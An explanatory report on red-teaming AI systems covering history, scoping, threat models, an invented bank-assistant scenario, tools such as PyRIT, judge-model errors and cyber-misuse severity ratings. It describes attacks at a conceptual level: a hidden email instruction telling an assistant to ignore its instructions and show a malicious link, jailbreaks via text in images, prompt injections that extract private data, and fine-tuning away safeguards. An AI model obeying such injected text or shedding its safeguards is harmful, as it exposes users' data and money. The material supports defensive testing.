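# Red teaming AI systems: scope, zero trust and the protection of model weights

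## What is AI red teaming, and what does it help protect?

AI red teaming is testing, authorised by an AI system's owner, in which people, or programs working for them, act as adversaries or critics of the system to find out how it fails. Their findings go to whoever can repair it. In US government usage, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *red team*, a red team imitates an adversary's attack on an organisation to improve its security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team.

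*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from their work at Microsoft. An assistant that runs on a language model summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. When the assistant reads the message to summarise it, it may well follow the hidden text, because language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions from the data they are processing. A user who clicks the link can lose private data or install malware. A red team tries the same attack, with permission, before a real scammer does.

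This attack is a prompt injection, which redirects a model from its user's task through instructions hidden in material it reads. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate ordinary users with no hostile intent, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. They think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately elicits it.

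### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from Prussian army war games. In 1812 a nobleman named Reisswitz presented a tabletop war game to the king, and in 1824 the army adopted his son's improved version to train officers. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US military, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States.

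Red teams have a purpose beyond winning the game, which *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes as challenging an institution's assumptions by "thinking like the enemy". After its analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers to bring contrary thinking into their planning.

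Computer security specialists borrowed the term for a more concrete task. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, began using independent evaluators to simulate attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, grew out of this tradition. At first it looked for conventional security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. Less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise at the time. By October 2024 the Microsoft team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

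Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers mostly use red teaming to look for faults in an existing model, whereas the older exercise questioned the plan itself. They would bring in the red team before anyone writes code, to ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how adversaries might exploit the system, and what the system must never do. A team that receives a finished model a few weeks before launch can hardly ask whether the problem needs AI.

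The complaint is fair, but the narrowing began well before AI, since NSA evaluators were already attacking finished systems in the 1980s. Not everyone regrets it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats imitating adversaries as the defining feature of red teaming, and argues that AI red teams should join the cybersecurity discipline and adopt its formal rules. Both papers recommend that testers look beyond the model to the system around it, though practice varies.

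### Neighbouring kinds of test

People often confuse red teaming with several other practices for finding problems in AI systems, but each is used to answer a different question.

| Practice | Question |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | How could someone, hostile or merely unlucky, make this system fail? |
| Penetration testing | Can an attacker get past the security features, and what damage follows? |
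| Benchmarking | How does this model score on a fixed set of tasks, beside other models? |
| Auditing | Does the developer do what a law, a standard or its own policy requires? |
| Monitoring | What is going wrong now that people are using the system? |

AI red teaming is most similar to penetration testing, which the University at Albany's glossary (2019) defines as authorised evaluators mimicking real attacks to find ways around the security of an application, system or network. A red team may do this, but it may also study behaviour that involves no break-in, such as what a chatbot tells a grieving user.

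*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts a red-team scenario as a penetration-test finding only if the tester establishes a feasible route by which an adversary could influence the system and connects the resulting behaviour to a violation of the system's operational objectives. A tester who got the email assistant to print an odd link would also have to show that an outsider can plant the text and that the link exposes the user's data.

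Cyber red teams and AI red teams have had little to do with each other. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with a client or scanning the wider system for vulnerabilities. Published papers may understate what companies do in private, though, and Microsoft's team tests for weaknesses in both AI components and the wider system.

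Red teaming differs from benchmarking in who chooses the test and when. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so the scores are easy to compare, but the questions can cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. In one red teaming exercise, Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to know whether a persuasive model could run scams. They jailbroke one and connected it to speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

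That freedom makes results harder to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that can change an outcome. Automation also blurs the distinction between red teaming and benchmarking. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, using a program to launch a large set of attacks and count the successes is close to benchmarking. The guide to good evaluation practice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, nonetheless excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses bad requests.

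Auditors need a standard to check against, but a red team can look for failures without one. This matters because a developer could follow its safety policy fully and still release an assistant that obeys instructions in strangers' emails. Audit standards are also still unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their published safety frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

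Monitoring covers the period after release. NIST calls it crucial because AI systems behave in variable and unpredictable ways that no test before release can fully anticipate. NIST has also tried an intermediate step, a pilot in which evaluators combined model testing and red teaming with field testing, where people use a system in realistic scenarios (NIST, 2025).

### The parts of an AI system

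Before attacking anything, a red team needs a threat model, which is a description of what the owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what resources those attackers have, and which routes they might take. The email assistant has six parts worth listing in its threat model.

The first thing to protect is the training data, the text and other material the model learned from. An attacker could steal this data, which may include medical records or other private information, or poison it by adding examples that cause a fault which appears only much later. Training produces the weights, the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An attacker could also alter them in place to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal.

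Serving software loads the weights onto computers, passes requests to the model, applies filters and returns the answers. Its weaknesses are often ordinary. Microsoft's team found an AI video service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool, so a malicious video file could give an attacker access to the service's internal resources. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

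Users and other programs reach the model through an endpoint, the network address that receives requests and returns outputs. An attacker can use the endpoint to try jailbreaks, overload the service, or send enough queries to recover pieces of the training data or imitate the model. Some attackers only need to eavesdrop on the traffic. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. The flaw was in how the replies were transmitted, so changing the model would not have fixed it.

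Red teaming also helps protect the documents and tools connected to an assistant, such as a mailbox, shared files, a calendar and sometimes the ability to run code. An attacker can steal documents through the assistant or hide instructions in them. An attacker can also misuse the tools, for example by hijacking an assistant that has permission to send mail and making it send messages. In one Microsoft operation, testers used one prompt injection to learn which internal functions a system had and another to make it write a script that called them. Running the script extracted private user data.

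Finally, red teaming helps protect users. Attackers can steal their accounts and conversations, and scammers can exploit their trust in the assistant. Some users are attackers themselves. Sinha and colleagues stress that real adversaries target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI.

### Holding the weights and using an endpoint

Someone with access to an endpoint can only send requests to the model. The model stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, where the operator can filter each request, watch for misuse, close an account and change the model for everyone at once.

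*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b because that model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. When the paper was written, gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

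Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model without its filters, because filters are separate programs. The refusals that the model learned in training are part of the weights, but the holder can remove these too by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

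According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeping dangerous material out of the training data protects against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. The method is not yet dependable, and Casper and colleagues cite one attempt, on gpt-oss, that was ineffective.

The developer also cannot log the holder's requests or suspend their account. Hosting sites can delete their copies of an open model, which slows down casual users but does not remove copies already on people's own disks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

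Some endpoints offer a middle ground by letting customers fine-tune a model. Several of the experiments in which researchers removed safeguards used these endpoints, but the developer can at least inspect a training job and refuse it.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns weights that developers released deliberately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. The evidence should also apply to stolen weights, however, because a file of weights runs the same way however its holder got it. Theft could well be worse than open release, because a developer who plans an open release can first test what happens when strangers retrain the model. The developer of a closed model may be relying on filters and account checks that don't come with the stolen weights.

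### How the defences fit together

Suppose a red team shows that the email assistant obeys hidden text. The developer can train the model to resist and screen incoming mail, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. Some of the protection must therefore come from outside the model. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for access and grants nothing merely because the request comes from inside the network. Under zero trust, the hijacked assistant could still misuse the mailbox it was working on, but it could not open the company's other files or reach the servers that store the weights.

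G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, lists red teaming, encryption, access controls that require more than one party, and zero-trust architecture among the safeguards for the third of its four risk levels. Model weights need the strictest protection because a company can't recall a copy once someone else has it, whereas it can patch a filter, reset a password or restore a damaged file from a backup.

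## How should the scope and threat model of an exercise be set?

Before an exercise starts, the system's owner and the red team agree on a scope, a written statement of what the testers may attack, by what means, for how long and with what access. They need one because nobody has time to try every attack on every part of a system, and the threat model helps them choose which attacks to try and on which parts.

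Scopes vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers 228 exercises and methods, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers gave testers a chat window to a model that could only produce text, while others gave them programming access to a working agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a mailbox or a payment system. Some asked for any harmful behaviour, and others for failures in one named field, such as medicine. A half-hour chat and a two-week attack on an agent might both be reported as finding "no serious problems", so readers need to know the scope to interpret the result.

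### From assets to success criteria

Published guides broadly agree on the order of work. In *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP AI Exchange, testers define their objectives, study the system, identify threats, and then write attack scenarios.

The objectives depend on the assets, meaning anything whose loss or damage the owner would find unacceptable. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to name assets before they think about attacks, and to count users' safety, their trust in the answers, and the integrity of an agent's actions as assets alongside stored data. Teams often neglect trust and correctness because they are abstract, although Microsoft thinks failures there do the most lasting damage. Teams should also use the list of assets to identify a few things the system must never do. The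 email assistant, for example, must never send one user's messages to another. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) also starts from assets, whereas existing frameworks analyse individual attacks within particular products. It works out how each vulnerability, whether conventional or specific to AI, would affect those assets. One advantage of this approach is that the analysis stays relevant for longer, because new attacks appear all the time but an owner's list of unacceptable losses changes slowly.

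The testers then list the components and trace the connections between them. Under the red-teaming guide that Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, published in March 2025, they start with system and network diagrams and follow the language model's inputs and outputs through the other components. They look for places where someone who controls the model's output could also gain control of something else. For example, if a model writes database queries and another program runs them, a manipulated output can cause an unauthorised change to the database. The testers also record where each component came from, what permissions each plug-in has and what filters are already in place. Microsoft warns that the diagram must match the system as it actually runs, because design documents simplify and many teams find that AI systems fail in the gaps between components.

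Once the map is done, the team can describe plausible adversaries. Japan AISI sorts them partly by whether they attack over the internet, from an office or from inside a data centre. Sinha and colleagues want the profiles to be based on intelligence about real attackers and on the system's own logs. They also repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores other ways an attacker could get the same content, such as a web search. It is useful to check any proposed threat for such alternatives, and an attack belongs low on the list if the adversary has an easier way to get what they want. Microsoft would also include people who mean no harm, such as a user who treats a wrong answer as expert advice.

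The adversary also determines what kind of red team the owner needs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes specifications that match the testers' expertise, numbers, time and starting access to those of the attacker they imitate, using RAND's attacker classes. A team that imitates the best-resourced states might start with an insider's credentials, physical access to the building and detailed knowledge of the system. Two people with a public chat window and an afternoon can imitate a curious customer, but if they fail to break in, the owner learns almost nothing about whether a state intelligence service could.

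Testers can have three levels of access to a system. Black-box testers know nothing about its internals, white-box testers know its design and can often read its code, and grey-box testers have partial knowledge. Japan AISI expects most exercises to mix these levels, partly because a company that rents a model can usually test it only from the outside but can inspect the parts it built. Black-box testing comes closest to an outsider's position, but testers may take most of a week to discover what the owner could have told them at the start. A real attacker may have months to learn the same things, so giving the team some inside knowledge is often more realistic for a short test.

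The owner must also decide where the test happens. An attack on the live system tests the real defences, but it may slow the service or, if the model learns from its users, leave the model worse. Using a staging environment, a copy kept for testing, avoids these risks, but the results may not apply to the live system.

The guides disagree on how to rank routes of attack. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied impact by likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for very large services, where a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It would set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. Sinha and colleagues recommend weighing both the size of a risk and the likelihood that someone will exploit it.

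Microsoft's argument is weaker for smaller services. An assistant that handles 20,000 conversations a day would have a one-in-a-million failure about every seven weeks. A company might accept that rate for rude replies but not for leaked bank statements. A team with ten days also can't investigate every possible disaster, however unlikely. A workable compromise is to choose which outcomes to test by their impact, then try the easiest route to each one first.

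The parties still have to set the exclusions, the timetable and the criteria for success. Exclusions usually cover anything that could hurt outsiders, such as flooding a supplier's service with requests. The timetable should leave time for repairs before release. A model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so Japan AISI advises setting the criterion for success and the number of repetitions in advance. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 36% chance of failing in all of twenty independent attempts. The parties also have to agree whether the testers should point out that an attack looks possible, gather evidence that it would work, or carry it out.

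Sinha and colleagues make the host organisation responsible for defining the scope, the threats that matter most and the reports or demonstrations it wants back, and for giving testers who act in good faith reasonable legal protection. The red team is responsible for contributing its experience and staying within the limits. None of this has to be final at the start. Under Japan AISI's procedure, for example, the planning stage produces only candidate entry points and attackers, and the team chooses among them later, when it writes the attack scenarios.

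### Microsoft's ontology

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft record their attacks in a standard form that they call an ontology. It has five parts:

- **System:** the model or product under test.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
- **Tactics and techniques:** the broad stages of the attack, and the methods used at each stage.
- **Weakness:** the fault that makes the attack possible.
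- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

In the email example, the system is the assistant and the mailbox it reads, and the actor is a scammer. The technique is a prompt injection, the weakness is the model's confusion of data with instructions, and the impact is stolen data or malware. The most useful feature of the scheme is that it separates weakness from impact. An assistant with the same weakness, but with no private data to read and no way to display a link, would give the scammer very little.

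The Microsoft team recommends starting with impact, although it comes last in the form, and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. To anticipate impacts, the team considers what the system can do and where people use it. Larger models can often read text in unusual encodings, which an attacker can use to disguise instructions. This attack doesn't work on a small model that can't read the encoding. A model that helps with short stories in one product may summarise patients' records in another, where the same mistake could injure someone.

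The team's workload also shows why the surrounding product matters. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, a trade-press account of the 80 operations, reports that apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. About three quarters of the products were therefore something other than a bare model, and a team that tested only models would not have examined them in the form customers use.

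These percentages are shares of products, not of failures, and they come from a company that sells a great deal of software, so a laboratory that mainly trains models would have a different mix. The advice to begin with impact is based on the Microsoft team's experience. The team did not run matched operations to test whether starting from impacts finds more than starting from a list of known attacks. Still, the advice fits the reasoning behind asset-first threat modelling and takes almost no extra effort to follow.

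### Model, deployed system or whole life cycle

The best argument for testing the model alone is that one model can underlie thousands of products, so a fault that its developer finds and repairs is repaired for all of them. Testers can also send the same inputs to two versions of a model, or to two companies' models, and compare the results as they would with a benchmark. Model tests need no customer data and can't accidentally transfer anyone's money. Some faults, such as helping users design a weapon, are in the model itself, and a company that rents the model can't retrain it. Sinha and colleagues describe a related position, held by people who think AI differs in kind from other software and that the structures of cybersecurity would hold back such a fast-changing field.

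A model-only scope is clearly better on cost and repeatability, but its advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that organisations use different protocols, threat models, numbers of attempts and judges, which makes models difficult to compare, and that no single broad safety protocol covers the leading models. Testing a model by itself makes comparison possible, but the tests still have to be standardised.

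The claim that one test serves many products has limits too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for each model, with a notice that its results apply only to that release and do not automatically carry over to versions that others have fine-tuned. The earlier experiments on removing safeguards showed that fine-tuning can undo what the developer tested. Even an unchanged model may behave differently in a product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) presents evidence that a model's output depends on how people reach it and whether it can search the web. Benchmarks that examine a single access layer, usually one that ordinary users never touch, can't establish whether the product answers as accurately or applies its safeguards as consistently.

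The larger omission is the actions an agent takes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red teaming a language model, which looks for a prompt that elicits harmful text, from red teaming an agent, which looks for a sequence of inputs that elicits a harmful action. Only the second kind of test would catch an agent that replies politely while sending data out through one of its tools.

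In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues argue for testing the whole deployed system, since most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Their most persuasive point is that components that are safe individually can form a vulnerable system, while a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. A model can therefore pass a model-only test even though the product built on it is dangerous, or fail one even though the product is safe.

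Experience with agents supports testing the whole system. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), written after twelve months of tests on deployed agents, Microsoft's red team concluded that evaluating the model alone will not reveal some of the failures it now considers mandatory to test for. These failures build up over the course of a task, so testers have to run the whole task. Japan AISI reaches the same conclusion for companies that rent a model, because even good testing by the supplier does not establish that the complete system is secure. A system scope can still include the model. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) lists it as one of four areas to test, along with the implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while running.

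Red teaming a full AI system costs more than testing the model alone, mainly because it requires several kinds of specialist. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, puts security professionals and data scientists on the same red team. It would have conventional security teams look for technical vulnerabilities, machine-learning researchers look for faults in the model, and responsible-AI teams look at harm and abuse. Results are also harder to repeat because the documents, plug-ins and permissions around a model keep changing, and a result for one company's assistant may not apply to another's. Some faults may also go undetected. Japan AISI notes that poisoned training data is very difficult to identify after training without access to the data. Tests on a staging copy can also miss problems because the copy is simpler than the real deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*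 warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in new and more complex ones.

Majumdar and colleagues would widen the scope further, to the system's entire life. They call this macro-level red teaming and divide it into seven stages, each with its own questions.

| Stage | Examples of what the red team would ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI? What must the system never do? |
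| Design | How might the parts fail together? Will users rely on it too much? |
| Data | Whom do the data leave out? Could someone tamper with them? |
| Development | Could a compromised software library alter the model? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, does the service degrade gently or collapse? |
| Maintenance | Would monitoring catch a slow decline in quality? |
| Retirement | What data survive in backups? What still depends on the old system? |

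Micro-level red teaming runs alongside macro-level red teaming and tests the model itself for the limits of its abilities, edge cases and built-in risks. Each level is supposed to inform the other. If the macro-level team learns that many users will be elderly, the micro-level team can test how the model handles confused questions. If the micro-level team finds that the model invents policies, the macro-level team can reconsider where to use it.

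The strongest reason for a scope this wide is that a red team testing a finished tool may show that it is easy to misuse only after the company has advertised it and trained staff to depend on it. NVIDIA also maps its assessments from ideation to end-of-life, reasoning that the phases depend on each other and a compromise of one will probably affect the rest. Its aim is more modest, though, as the map locates each finding and helps the right team pick it up without requiring anyone to test all the phases at once.

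The full life-cycle scope is the most expensive of the three positions and the hardest to repeat. Two groups debating whether a company needs a chatbot may reach opposite conclusions, and neither conclusion is a measurement. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that organisations would have to change how their departments work together, that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and that the tools to track weaknesses across a whole system still need developing. With a fixed budget, this scope could also miss many problems that it covers in principle, because discussing matters such as data retention takes time away from attacking the product.

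For a company about to release a product, the deployed system is the best default scope, because attackers will face that system and the company can change its tools and permissions. The model's developer should still test the model, since no customer can do so for everyone else, and should publish the version and settings that the results cover. Life-cycle questions take little effort when the owner asks them before a specific decision, such as connecting a new tool, and they don't have to wait for a permanent programme.

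### An invented example: a bank's support assistant

In this invented example, a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions on its website. Its engineers download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on transcripts of past support calls, so the bank stores its own version of the weights. The assistant looks up answers in a document store that holds product terms and customers' letters. It can also call a refund tool that returns fees of up to £200. Anyone on the internet can reach the assistant's endpoint.

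The bank and its red team agree on this scope:

| Item | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Must never happen | The bank pays a refund it does not owe; a customer sees another customer's letters; a copy of the weights leaves the bank |
| Components | Fine-tuned model, document store, refund tool, public endpoint, weight storage |
| People to imitate | A dishonest customer; a fraudster who sends in a letter with hidden instructions; a contractor with an ordinary staff login; a confused customer |
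| Access | Test accounts at the endpoint; code and permission settings for the refund tool; a contractor's login for the weight storage |
| Order of work | Refunds, then letters, then weights |
| Exclusions | Real customers and real money; overloading the service; the cloud supplier's own systems |
| Time and place | Ten working days on a staging copy, finishing four weeks before release |
| Success | The test ledger shows a refund the rules forbid; one test customer sees another's letter; a tester opens a dummy file placed beside the weights |

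The team starts with refunds because a stranger can attempt them from anywhere and collect money straight away. Stealing the weights might do more damage, but in this threat model it requires a staff login. Giving the testers that login makes this part an assumed-breach test, which assumes an attacker already has a foothold. The dummy file lets the testers prove, without copying the weights, that they could have reached them.

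Now suppose the bank had chosen a model-only scope. The testers would load the fine-tuned model, send it several thousand prompts and grade the replies. They might learn that it resists insults, declines to give illegal advice and seldom invents a policy, which would be useful to the bank. But they would not test the refund tool, which might check that a request came from the assistant without checking that the customer had paid the fee. That fault is in the tool's code, so grading replies would not reveal it. The bank could fix it by making the tool check the ledger before issuing a refund, and the fix would work even when someone fools the model.

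The same narrow test could also raise a false alarm. Testers might talk the model into promising a £200 refund and report a serious failure. But if the tool already checks the ledger, the refund won't be paid, and the bank has the smaller problem of a customer holding a written promise it does not intend to keep. Testers can tell which problem the bank has only if they include the tool in the test. Including it can also reveal problems that neither the model nor the tool would flag, such as ten small refunds that are each below the threshold for staff approval.

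A model-only test would miss the stored weights for a simpler reason. The testers need the weights to run the model, so they take them as given and would have no reason to check whether the contractor's login opens the folder where the bank keeps them, which it does. A thief who copied that folder could search the model for details it had memorised from the support calls, and could practise attacks on the copy in private. Japan AISI describes attackers practising in this way on copies they have made by analysing a model's answers. A model-only test could even make theft easier if the bank sent the weights to an outside company's laptops.

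The bank should settle two further questions before the ten-day exercise. Before fine-tuning, it should decide whether to strip customers' names from the transcripts. It should also decide, before building the refund tool, whether an assistant that anyone on the internet can use needs to pay out money at all. The assistant could prepare each refund and leave the payment to a member of staff.

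## How is a red-team exercise carried out?

Once the scope is agreed, the testers study the system, attack it by hand, use software to repeat and vary the attacks, and decide which outputs count as failures. They rate and report what they find, the system's engineers fix the problems, and the testers attack again. The team moves back and forth between these steps, because an odd reply later in the exercise may show that they misunderstood the system at the start.

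### Reconnaissance and manual probing

Reconnaissance means learning how the system behaves before trying to break it. The team's security specialists look for reachable services and outdated software, while its language-model specialists find out what kinds of input the model accepts and where it starts refusing. In the earlier bank example, the team would want to know which documents the assistant can search and what makes it call the refund tool.

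A tester then attacks by hand, changing the wording, the format or the cover story and watching how the replies change. This is slow, but a person can notice a failure that nobody thought to list. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise starting with simple techniques because real adversaries are more likely to use them. They cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a machine-learning phishing detector, where the scammers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Researchers have also developed gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find input that will produce the output an attacker wants. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

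In one of the team's own cases, the testers played a hostile user with ordinary access to a model that takes a picture and a typed question and replies in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the testers put the instructions in text over a picture. The developer's safety training had evidently covered typed requests much better than images, and the testers didn't need to know anything about the model's internals to discover this.

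The other case is the video service with the outdated copy of FFmpeg. The testers scanned the services that the application used, uploaded a specially made video file and checked the replies for details of internal resources. The flaw was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to machines that the attacker can't reach directly. Web developers have known about this kind of flaw for years. The testers could exploit it without deceiving a model, and retraining a model would not have fixed it.

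The team chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often simple attacks work. Bullwinkel and colleagues do give a reason to expect frequent success, which is that most models still take little effort to jailbreak, so attackers don't need more demanding methods. That reason will weaken as developers block simple attacks. A team imitating a well-funded state should already be trying the more demanding methods too.

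### Automated variation

A failure found by hand is a single event. The owner also needs to know how often it happens and whether it survives a change of wording or language, and software can answer that much faster than a person typing. Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool) is a free, open-source toolkit for this work. It grew out of scripts that the company's red team wrote in 2022, and it supplies four main kinds of component:

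- collections of prompts to start from
- converters, which rewrite a prompt, for example in a different encoding
- attack strategies, some of which hold a conversation and adapt to each reply
- scorers, which label the outputs

By December 2026 testers could run PyRIT as a command-line scanner, use its browser interface to explore a system, or write their own attacks in Python. PyRIT can send requests to a model or operate a complete application through an automated web browser. It is especially useful for repeating tests, because a team can run the same attacks before and after a fix, or send one prompt many times to estimate how often it succeeds.

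PyRIT is less useful for finding out what an agent did. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. At the bank, it could send a thousand refund requests and record the replies, but the testers would have to connect it to the test ledger themselves to learn whether any money moved.

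Newer tools also automate the setup. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent from the company Dreadnode that takes an objective in plain language, assembles and runs the attacks, and writes the report. Testers no longer have to write code, but someone still has to choose a sensible objective and check the report. Thigpen (2025), at Microsoft, recommends a similar division of labour, in which automated tools find possible risks and human experts analyse them. The attack software also needs guarding, since PyRIT can use models without safeguards to jailbreak other models.

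### Judging the outputs

Automated attacks produce more text than anyone can read, so testers use software to sort it. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) describes how PyRIT at first searched for fixed strings, such as a secret password or the word "Sorry". This is still the best method when success is a plain fact, but it works badly for harmful advice, which can take any form, so the Microsoft team began using language models as judges.

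The judge models wrongly flagged replies that were off-topic or merely sounded dangerous, and they passed harmful ones that came with disclaimers and polite phrasing. A false alarm can cut a test short, because PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as the judge reports success. To measure the errors, colleagues and outside experts graded several hundred examples by hand, and the team now compares the judges' verdicts with those grades. It records a separate result for each combination of model, instructions and settings, since changing any of them may change the verdicts.

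*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined false alarms on a larger scale. People graded 6,642 answers that one judge model had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The problem is worst for attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep the one the judge rates most harmful, because this also selects for the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. Four other judge models, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, did little better than chance. That was an unusually hard test, because the selection contained only answers that had already been flagged, rightly or wrongly, and left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise.

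Other judges miss real successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judge models the same 900 responses to harmful requests. One small model labelled none of them as compliance, while a larger one found 179 cases. The small model still agreed with a reference judge 78% of the time, because most of the responses were obvious refusals. It and other small models tended to label harmful answers as "evasive" when they were written as stories or historical accounts. The reference judge was also a language model and probably undercounted compliance, since human graders found nearly twice as much in a sample.

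A company can appear to improve its security by changing the evaluator that judges the model's responses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Garak, a popular open-source scanner, by applying two evaluators to the same responses. The evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

Testers should use a program to check hard facts, such as an entry in a ledger, and a judge model to classify the rest. A person should then read every answer that might count as a serious finding, along with a random sample of those the judge passed. Counting how often the judge used each label takes almost no effort and would have exposed the judge model that never labelled an answer as compliant.

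Some answers need a specialist to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues find judge models adequate for spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but unreliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A layperson can tell that a model has agreed to help with a weapon, but may not know whether its instructions would work. The graders for *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions were wrong. That is reasonable for measuring refusals, but an owner deciding whether to delay a release needs to know how much real help the model gave.

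Experts can save time by writing the grading questions in advance. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues had experts write 1,010 adversarial prompts, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions that an automated judge answers about the model's response. An expert still has to read any response that the questions don't cover.

### Severity and Scale AI's cyber-misuse study

Testers usually propose a severity rating for each failure, using a scale they have agreed with the owner. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and governments, does this in cybersecurity. Its graders give two scores. They score the user's request before reading the reply, because a harmless or dangerous reply would make the request itself look more innocent or malicious. They then score how much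 closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user then only has to find a target and doesn't have to write the code.

The two scores together give a rating of critical, high or medium. If the model supplies a working attack scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Graders ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester" and score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker can't escape notice by requesting a tool in three innocent-looking pieces.

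In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

| Models | Share of prompts that produced a violation |
|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% |
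| Best two closed models | Under 1% |

A few grading mistakes could not explain the gap between 44% and under 1%. The lowest rates are more sensitive to such mistakes, because 1% of 1,849 is about 18 replies, and if the judge missed another 18, the true rate would be twice as high. Each prompt was also a single message, and Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, with cyber experts examining what it builds. An agent could do better or worse than these figures suggest.

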